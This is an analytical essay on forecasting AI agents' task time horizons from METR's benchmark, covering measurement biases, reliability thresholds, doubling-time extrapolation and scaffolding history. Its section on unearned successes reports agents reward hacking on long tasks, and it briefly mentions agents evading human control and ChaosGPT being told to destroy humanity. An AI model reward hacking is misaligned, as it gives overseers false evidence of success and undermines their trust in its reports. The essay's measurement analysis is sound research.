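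METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% with the new task suite. That is 0.63 of a doubling, nearly as large as the error in Cotra's forecast. METR attributes most such changes to the different tasks and to random noise. It had added 73 tasks and dropped 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It had also revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, were easy to reward-hack or had scoring errors.

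METR also moved its runs to new software, which had a smaller effect. On identical tasks, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR thinks the old scaffold was slightly better at eliciting what these two models could do. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

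The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. As a result, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured times from people for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The interval therefore narrowed because METR tested agents on more long tasks, even though it knew no more than before about how long those tasks take people.

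Even 31 long tasks soon proved too few. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. If an agent solves most of the hardest tasks, it fails too few of them to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

This problem affects the 80% horizon less, because that horizon falls among shorter tasks and the suite has many more of them. Naam puts it at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. The model's 50% horizon looked about a third longer than Opus 4.6's, but its 80% horizon was more than three times as long, so the shortage of hard tasks may have hidden much of the improvement. However, the 80% figures are also erratic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but managed only 27 minutes at 80%, about the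 same as older models.

METR had anticipated the shortage. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. Kinniment and colleagues added these in the update of 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include ones with far longer estimated human completion times and more open-ended ones, and that models are still weaker at work that requires judgement.

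The working-week horizon that Faisal reports is probably the best figure available, but it isn't directly comparable to the 16 hours for Mythos Preview, because the tasks changed in between. Given what happened with GPT-5 in January, it would not be surprising if the change of tasks alone shifted the figure by half a doubling. Kinniment and colleagues themselves say in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is the amount of skilled work required. If four professionals each spent 40 hours on a single task, that would take 160 hours, about a month of one person's time, and they might still fail.

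### Whose hours they are

Some of the harshest criticism concerns METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin accuses METR of relying on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers and of not being fully open about it. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten people's lives.

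The sample is small. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks, about 66, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Together with METR's own count of long tasks, this implies that about a fifth of the lengths below eight hours are estimates, as are more than four-fifths of those above. The human data are therefore weakest at the top of the scale, where METR has to place the newest agents.

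METR's human completion times could be biased in either direction. METR says that its testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They might be faster than a typical programmer. But they start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and thinks its times probably overestimate what a professional would need on a familiar project. Naam cites an estimate that the gap could be as large as tenfold, in which case a 40-hour task might take only four hours for someone who already knows the project.

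Another bias runs in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so it leaves out a person who worked for ten hours and gave up, even though the task was evidently long for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons to allow for failed attempts, and they rose by 28–47%.

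ErnestScribbler also treated the human times as uncertain, whereas METR treats them as exactly known. This widened the models' confidence intervals by only 14%, because errors in individual task times partly cancel out over many tasks. The errors would not cancel if METR's testers were all faster or all slower than the relevant population. If they differed from it by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

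The same error would hardly affect the trend. If the testers are twice as fast as ordinary programmers on every task, every model's horizon should be twice as long, but the time it takes horizons to double stays the same. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The trend could be off by more if the bias grows with task difficulty. If METR gave the harder tasks to its strongest testers, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

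Witkin's complaint about the testers is therefore a good reason to distrust the number of hours, but a much weaker one to distrust its growth. His conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing is also too strong. Nguyen and Fithian found that across METR's whole suite, how long a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI, which would be unlikely if the times were arbitrary.

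Witkin's criticism of the tasks is stronger, and METR largely agrees with it. The original paper listed several ways in which the tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes them. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work. None of the tasks requires the agent to cooperate or compete with another agent. Few require it to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalise a mistake severely. Most of these differences probably make the tasks easier than real work, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

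Mistakes carry no penalty in the benchmark tasks. This matters especially for judging the risk of loss of control, because one mistake might expose an agent that is trying to evade human control. An agent's time horizon for such work could be far shorter than for repairing software, where it can run the tests, see them fail and try again.

METR doesn't claim that its horizons apply to all work, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The method also works badly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried it on understanding videos, the time a task took humans was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. Other researchers found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

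### Success half the time

When METR published its result for Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a chart that requires success only half the time doesn't address it. He also disputed the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart. The chart had run out of tasks at the 50% level, but it had plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%.

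Marcus is right about the remaining room, as the 4-hour figure for Mythos Preview shows. METR already publishes 80% horizons, which it says follow a very similar trend to the 50% ones, and it infers that horizons at higher reliability would probably do the same. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

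The formula shows how much the choice of bar matters. For Opus 4.6, with b at 0.41, it gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 95% | about 5 minutes |
| 99% | under 20 seconds |

The last two rows are not very reliable. Few of METR's tasks are both that short and that informative, so the figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape near the top. But the large drop from a 50% horizon of 12 hours to an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes comes from METR's own estimates. If horizons doubled every four months, the 80% horizon would take a little over a year to reach 12 hours.

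METR's inference that the trends are parallel has some independent support. If all models had the same slope b, they would also have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons, so the two trends would be parallel. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own b, with a version in which all models share one. On tasks left out of the fitting, the shared version predicted better on eleven of twelve measures. This suggests that some of the apparent differences in slope between models are noise, and noise may also explain part of Mythos Preview's unusually good result at 80%. The comparison doesn't show that the 99% trend is also parallel, because too few tasks can test that.

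The appropriate bar depends on the use, as with pass@k and pass^k. Marcus's objection is a good reply to people who conclude from the chart that agents will take over whole jobs, but it is less reassuring about misuse.

He also points out that the chart doesn't show where the improvement came from. He suspects that much of it came from tools such as code interpreters and better scaffolds, not larger models. This hardly matters for measuring what agents can do now, since anyone who uses the model can use the scaffold too. It matters more for predicting future progress, because the two sources of improvement could stop producing gains at different times.

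### Successes that agents didn't earn

Reward hacking can distort the numbers more directly, because it adds false successes to the data. In its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR found that at least 16% of agents' successes on tasks longer than eight hours came from reward hacking. Through the review described above, METR corrects the scores of the runs it catches before fitting the curve, so those runs don't inflate the published horizon.

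A rough calculation shows how much hacks could inflate the horizon without the review. Suppose an agent appears to succeed on half of all 12-hour tasks, but 16% of those successes are hacks. Its success rate excluding hacks is then 42%. With b at 0.41, that drop equals about 0.8 of a doubling, so the horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7. This error is smaller than the statistical uncertainty for Opus 4.6, but it always makes the horizon too long, so adding more tasks wouldn't average it out.

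The true number of hacks may also be higher, since METR can count only those that somebody noticed. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cheat and produce longer records for people to read, so the review probably gets less reliable as horizons grow. Counting a hacked run as a failure can cause the opposite error and understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Removing tasks that are easy to hack, as METR did in January, avoids both errors.

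### A flat stretch in the scale

Nguyen and Fithian's main criticism is that METR's formula assumes every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To test this, they replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all AI models, and fitted its shape to the data. They also built a fuller statistical model that estimates a separate difficulty for each task, much as exam designers estimate each question's difficulty from who gets it right.

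Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range, as METR assumes, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

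Their curves predicted the results of left-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the corrected horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval. METR's researchers had tried flexible curves earlier and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, which left too little data for each curve.

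The finding weakens the overall trend less than it might seem to. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. When they rescaled these scores and compared them with METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to the corrected horizons. In effect, METR's straight line had been measuring general ability at these tasks and expressing it in minutes and hours. For models in the flat stretch, those times were somewhat wrong, but the ranking and the growth in ability were about right. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly don't dispute the exponential growth.

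The scale above 30 hours is a bigger worry, because their data end there. They see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for longer tasks. Perhaps a month-long task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a week-long one, because it is more of the same work. Then a small gain in ability would very quickly raise the true horizon from a week to a month. Or month-long projects might require something that week-long ones don't, such as noticing after two weeks that the original plan was wrong. The horizon could then stall while agents kept improving at all shorter tasks. So a forecaster who predicted the growth in ability exactly could still be very wrong about the horizon in hours.

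## Extrapolating the trend without fooling yourself

A forecast based on METR's chart needs a starting horizon and a doubling time. METR has published several doubling times, which differ because they cover different periods and tasks. Its headline figure in March 2025 was about seven months. When METR introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, it compared it with the old one. The brackets give METR's confidence intervals.

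| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on the new suite, although the two columns cover mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of older models such as GPT-4 and raised those of newer ones such as GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

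For the November 2026 update, Faisal reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. This doesn't show that growth has sped up since January, because the figure is just inside January's interval for the period since 2023 and Kinniment and colleagues had changed the tasks again. Newsroom America describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the newer figure for the period since 2023.

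Doubling times estimated over short periods are especially unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to then. Five months later, METR's original suite gave 109 days for 2024 and 2025 together, shorter than either earlier estimate. A few strong models late in 2025, and perhaps a different way of fitting the line, were enough to lower the estimate this much.

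Starting from the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the choice of doubling time has these effects:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 83 hours | 574 hours |
| 3.6 months | 121 hours | about 1,200 hours |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | 206 hours | about 3,500 hours |

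In 40-hour weeks, the two-year forecasts range from about three weeks of work to more than a year and a half.

The starting point can matter even more than the doubling time. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. Forecasts that assume doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months diverge by a factor of three each year, so they take more than two years to differ as much as the two ends of that interval. A record is also more likely than an average result to have benefited from luck, so extrapolating from the latest record tends to give too high a forecast. It is safer to start from a line fitted through several leading models. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

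The November result has the same problem. The rise from 12 hours in February to about 40 by November is 1.7 doublings in at most nine months, or about one every five months. But two readings are too few to estimate a growth rate. If the change of tasks shifted the later figure by half a doubling in either direction, the true doubling time could be anywhere from four months to more than seven.

A longer trend would have predicted this year's progress quite well. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extrapolating from there to the end of 2026 gives about 20 hours with the 196-day doubling time, and about 40 with the 131-day doubling time that METR published the same month. The 40-hour forecast matches what Faisal reports. This suggests that Cotra's January median of 24 hours was too low mostly because she gave too much weight to the years before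 2023, though one success doesn't prove that the 131-day trend is right.

### How errors compound over many steps

Exponential growth in task length sounds as though it should require enormous improvements in the underlying model. It may not, because of how errors compound. If an agent makes an error on a fraction q of its steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through n steps without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives

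n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 0.69 / q

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps therefore has a 50% chance of finishing about 69 steps without one. At an error rate of 0.1%, it has the same chance of finishing about 693. On a test of single steps, this improvement would look tiny, from 99% to 99.9%, but the agent could do tasks ten times as long. The horizon doubles each time the error rate halves, so a steady exponential trend in horizons requires only that the error rate keep halving at regular intervals.

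The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data. In his half-life model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls by half with each further horizon of length, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. The model needs only one number per agent, so anyone who knows the 50% horizon can calculate all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long. This is easy to test, using figures for GPT-5 from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder:

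| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h |

The half-life model's prediction is too long in every case, and for the two Opus models it is more than three times METR's "measured" value. The measured values come from METR's fitted logistic curve rather than raw observations, but differences this large and all in the same direction are unlikely to be noise. The agents fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies. The two curves also differ on long tasks. For Opus 4.6 on a 40-hour task, the half-life model gives a 10% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 33%.

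The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 200 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is just under 10 hours and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 27 minutes. With a single half-life of 10 hours, its 80% horizon would be more than 3 hours. The agent fails some short tasks because they are of the hard type, and completes some very long ones because they are of the easy type.

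METR's repeated runs also suggest that these failures aren't mostly random slips, because GPT-5 usually either passed every run of a task or failed every run. It may help to think of a task as a set of requirements, some of which the agent can't meet however often it tries. Longer tasks have more requirements, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't meet. This still produces something like Ord's curve, but the agent's horizon now grows when it learns to do things it previously couldn't, rather than when it makes fewer random slips. Those gains may come in jumps and may not carry over to fields where the agent has had little practice.

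The assumption of a constant error rate can also fail because the error rate rises during a job. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues gave models a long but very simple job, looking up numbers and keeping a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the only difficulty was carrying out the steps. Larger models kept going correctly for much longer than small ones, even when the small ones were nearly perfect on a single step, as the compounding argument predicts. But the error rate rose as the job went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering largely did.

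Errors that lead to more errors would make success fall faster with task length than Ord's model predicts. METR's data show a slower fall, so differences between its tasks seem to outweigh this effect. Small gains in reliability can still make a large difference to long jobs, but these two effects make a one-line formula an unreliable way to calculate a 99% horizon from a 50% horizon.

Horizons at different success rates can grow at different speeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Fitting METR's type of curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes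 to 16. This is a crude fit that relies on extending the curve below two hours, but the difference between the two horizons' growth may explain much of the disagreement over growth on real work. Naam uses 80% horizons to argue that the trend is far slower inside OpenAI than on METR's chart, but at 50%, OpenAI's figures suggest growth not much slower than METR's.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

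METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which would bend the line upwards. One argument for this is that human experts can finish projects that take months or years, so an agent that matched them at every length would have no finite horizon. If agents ever reach that level, the line has to become steeper first. People also expect AI to speed up AI research, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

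The difference between exponential and superexponential growth is small at first but later becomes enormous. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite a little over three years from now. After one year, it would be only about 30% longer than under a constant four-month doubling time, which is well within measurement error. After two years it would be more than six times as long, and after three years thousands of times as long. Both curves can therefore fit a year of data nearly equally well but give completely different forecasts for the end of the decade.

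The record doesn't clearly favour faster-than-exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But that comparison leaves out most of the models behind the recent acceleration. The published *AI 2027* curve, which was faster than exponential, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5's turned out to be only 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and none did. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026, only about three months behind the published curve, so a forecaster who had dismissed the curve altogether would have been badly surprised.

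There is better evidence that the trend became steeper at some point. By Lee's figures, the longest horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then doubled roughly every four months to reach GPT-5's three hours in August 2025. The scale can't easily explain this change. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons should have grown fastest while models were crossing that range, but they grew faster afterwards. Still, one increase in the growth rate doesn't show that the trend will keep getting steeper. It could stay at the new rate or go back to the old one.

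### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

The main argument for a slowdown is that the recent rate reflects a change that companies can make only once. Until 2024, companies used a small share of their training computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than the total by raising its share. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

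Suppose its share of training compute rises from 5% to 50%. That is a tenfold increase, on top of any growth in the total. If total training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase equals about 20 months of ordinary growth, but the company gets it only once. Even fourfold growth may be hard to sustain beyond about 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars. If companies stopped buying many more chips, they would have to rely on better hardware and more efficient methods.

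Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this explanation. It found faster progress on three measures that consist largely of programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models have to solve unusual machine learning problems without outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on that setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the change, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

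If this argument is right, the doubling time should return to about seven months once the shift is complete. People who made the argument early in 2026 expected the return to begin in 2026 or 2027, but the doubling time reported for November, 3.6 months, shows no sign of it. Greenblatt had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. He instead saw progress about 50% faster than the historical rate, which suggests that the boost doesn't arrive in one large jump. METR is confident that the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 didn't come from faster growth in training compute. The company could still have changed how it divided its compute, but METR's conclusion suggests that something besides scale now contributes to the trend.

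The argument is still a good reason to give a slowdown real weight, especially in forecasts beyond 2027. But it is less reassuring than it might seem. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. Agents would keep that lead even if the doubling time then returned to seven months.

### Whether capability has a speed

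All of these arguments assume that "faster" has a clear meaning. Gregory Lewis, who has worked as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that no existing measure of AI capability supports statements about speed. Saying that progress has accelerated requires a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, and test scores don't provide one. A student who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at the subject than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

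More sophisticated measures have the same difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. The size of a gain on this index depends on an assumed curve relating ability to benchmark scores, and other curves could fit the data about as well. Time horizons have this problem too, even though hours are a real quantity with a real zero. Lewis shows that a model's horizon is nearly an exponential function of the share of METR's tasks it completes, roughly doubling with each additional six percentage points. The same results therefore look like steady progress when plotted as scores and explosive progress when plotted as hours.

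He thinks the explosive version may reflect people more than AI. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time they need rises very steeply. A child, an adult and a mathematics student might take vastly different times to answer the same question without differing a millionfold in ability. Treating ability as proportional to hours also gives odd results. METR's chart puts Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719, so the step between them would be a greater advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

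Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 is partly an artefact. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the trend becomes steeper at about the point where models move between them. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement would look like a sudden speed-up. The Epoch index shows an acceleration at around the same time, but researchers were then introducing many new reasoning tests that suited the new reasoning models, so the two measures may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. As another sign that the two sets of METR tasks join badly, Lewis notes that counting the short tasks Opus 4.6 failed as passes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

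Lewis is right that "AI is twice as capable as last year" has no clear meaning, and that the chart alone can't show that intelligence is growing exponentially. But much of what a forecaster needs doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Any sensible scale puts the models in roughly the same order, and changing the scale doesn't change the date on which a model first passes a given point. "By December 2027, some agent will finish half of METR's 160-hour tasks" means the same thing whether the chart shows scores, hours or logarithms. So does the statement that agents passed Cotra's median of 24 hours before the end of 2026. Safety thresholds also depend on whether an agent can do a particular dangerous thing by a particular date.

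Extrapolation is more vulnerable to his objection. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon gives a completely different forecast from fitting one to the raw hours, and nothing in the idea of capability favours one over the other. The reason to use the logarithm is empirical. The straight line on METR's chart has forecast tolerably well for several years, though it could stop doing so.

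### Turning the trend into a range

A forecast of the 50% horizon for November 2027 might start from the roughly 40 hours that Faisal reports. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives 2.8 doublings in a year and a median of about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. The range has to allow for errors in both numbers. The doubling time might be between a little over three months and nearly seven, which adds or removes about one doubling over the year. The starting figure might be off by three-quarters of a doubling, given the changes in METR's tasks and the difficulty of measuring long horizons. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 doublings either way. Treating this as an 80% range gives about 120 to 660 hours.

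These widths are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose wider ones. The remaining 20% should cover both a sharp slowdown and growth that keeps accelerating. The forecaster has to specify the success rate, the kind of task, the version of the suite, and what happens if METR can no longer measure the result.

Turning the range into dates is often more useful for planning. An agent with a 40-hour horizon needs two more doublings to reach 160 hours, about a month of work. At 3.6 months per doubling, that happens around the end of June 2027, and at seven months, in January 2028. Anyone preparing a safeguard for such an agent should focus more on the June date.

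Forecasters should also define a break in the trend before the next result arrives, because afterwards almost any surprising model can look like one. A reasonable test would require three successive leading models, from at least two companies, to fall outside the range on the same side. They would have to do so on the same version of the suite and at both the 50% and 80% levels. The break should also still appear when the trend line starts a year earlier or later.

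Such a test will be slow. If the doubling time lengthened from 4.3 months to 7, the new trend would take 11 months to fall one doubling behind the old one. If it shortened from 4.3 months to 3.6, the new trend would take 22 months to get one doubling ahead, and by then the horizon would have grown about 70-fold.

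## Looking for ability that ordinary tests miss

A forecast based on METR's chart starts from how one model performed alone, in one scaffold, with a limit on how much text it could process. The same model may do better in a better scaffold, with more inference compute, or as one of many agents working together. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and in May 2026 it still had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

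### AutoGPT and the spring of 2023

In the spring of 2023, many people believed that existing models could become far more capable with only a better scaffold. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that turned the model into an agent. The user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 split it into tasks, ranked them and worked through them, with access to the web and a store of saved notes. AutoGPT was soon the top project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, built a similar system called BabyAGI in a few days, with GPT-4 writing the code.

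Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that such loops would bring fast gains. He expected an internet full of these agents within a year. His longer essay, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), compares a bare language model to a person who is fluent but has no goals, no memory of past events and no control over their own thinking. A scaffold can supply all three, and Herd thought each would make the others more useful. For example, better planning helps an agent look up the right things in its memory, which in turn helps it plan from what worked last time. Improving a scaffold also takes little computing power, so hobbyists and small firms could contribute. Herd added that many things might not work, and that larger models might overtake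 the whole approach.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing the same month, called the danger an "agent overhang". Models might keep improving while nobody turned them into agents, until someone suddenly did. So he was glad that people were trying to build agents while the models were weak. He expected AutoGPT and its imitators to remain severely limited in the short term and to perform much better with the next generation of models.

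He was right about the short term. AutoGPT strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left jobs half-finished. Somebody told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it made no progress. One early user, replying to Herd, was surprised that these agents drifted off course even when writing blog posts from a list. The user concluded that their own constant corrections had done much to keep ordinary chats on course.

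Herd's readers disagreed about what the failure meant. One reasoned that if GPT-4 had the underlying ability, even a crude loop should bring it out, so the failure was evidence against the whole approach. Another, who had spent a lot of time getting ChatGPT to run Dungeons & Dragons games, replied that the details of the scaffold mattered a great deal. AutoGPT's memory pasted up to 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of related old text into the model's instructions, which could easily distract the model from its goal. If so, the effect Herd described also works in reverse, because a badly designed memory can stop the model from carrying out a good plan.

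Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in May 2023 to play the video game Minecraft, was a partial exception. It also used GPT-4 without further training. It set itself gradually harder goals, wrote short programs to achieve them and saved the ones that worked to reuse. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as the best of the rival scaffolds, which included AutoGPT, and was the only one to make diamond tools. When the researchers removed the step in which GPT-4 checked whether it had succeeded, the number of items fell by 73%. But the model mattered too, since GPT-3.5 collected far fewer items in the same scaffold. Minecraft was also an easy setting for an agent, because Voyager received the state of the game as text and quickly found out whether a program had worked.

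Around the end of 2024, Herd gave two main reasons for the slow progress elsewhere. First, models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had expected. People seldom write down all the steps of their thinking, so the training text contained too few examples, and models needed specialised training, as in OpenAI's o1, to make up for this. Second, agents had trouble reading web pages, whose underlying code is often messy, until models could look at the page as an image. He also thought that developers had been more enthusiastic about better models than about better agents.

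The specialised training was reinforcement learning, which developers first applied to reasoning and then to whole runs in which the model uses tools. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster growth to developers scaling up reinforcement learning.

METR's results for old models also suggest that GPT-4 had little hidden ability as an agent. Even with METR's elicitation, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the newer suite, compared with about two hours for o3. METR may have put less effort into eliciting GPT-4's ability, but that is unlikely to explain a 35-fold difference.

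### What a better scaffold adds

A tester can measure how much a scaffold adds by changing only the scaffold and keeping the model, tasks and token budget the same. The tester should tune each scaffold on practice tasks and score it on different ones, because otherwise the winner may just be the one that best fits the test. METR's candidate scaffolds include Claude Code, Codex and a plain ReAct loop.

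Competent scaffolds seem to differ fairly little in how much ability they bring out. When METR changed its software in January, its estimates for three models moved by between a quarter and three-fifths of a doubling, or roughly one to two months of progress at the recent rate. A new kind of tool could still add much more, especially in a field where agents still lack a basic one, as they did when they couldn't see web pages.

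Comparing scaffolds is affordable for short tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. It also describes a $22,000 comparison of agent setups in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. If one scaffold costs 33 times as much to run as another, a better score may come from the extra compute rather than the design, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget.

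### Larger token budgets

Many tests give an agent a modest token budget and one chance to submit an answer, so an agent that fails may have run out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), compares such tests to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. AISI raised the budgets and found that fixed-budget scores understate what models can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* adds that newer models gained more from the extra compute than older ones, so tests with a small fixed budget may also underestimate how fast agents are improving.

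AISI also looked at how many tokens tasks of different lengths require. It used 211 software tasks from METR, attempted by 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 hacking exercises of its own, attempted by 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. For each task, AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, and compared this with the time the task takes a human expert. The relationship follows a power law:

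tokens needed ∝ tᵏ

Here t is the human time, and k determines how quickly the number of tokens needed grows with it. The Decoder reports that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, so k is about 1.7. Going from an hour to a 40-hour week gives a k of about 1.9. These rough figures imply that a task twice as long needs three to four times as many tokens.

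If horizons grow tenfold a year, the token budget needed to observe that growth rises roughly 50- to 75-fold a year. A tester who keeps the same budget will eventually see progress level off, even if the agents keep improving. AISI cautions that the variation around the relationship is large, that it has tested only these two fields, and that the minimum may fall as models improve. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved, which might need far more tokens or be impossible for current models at any budget.

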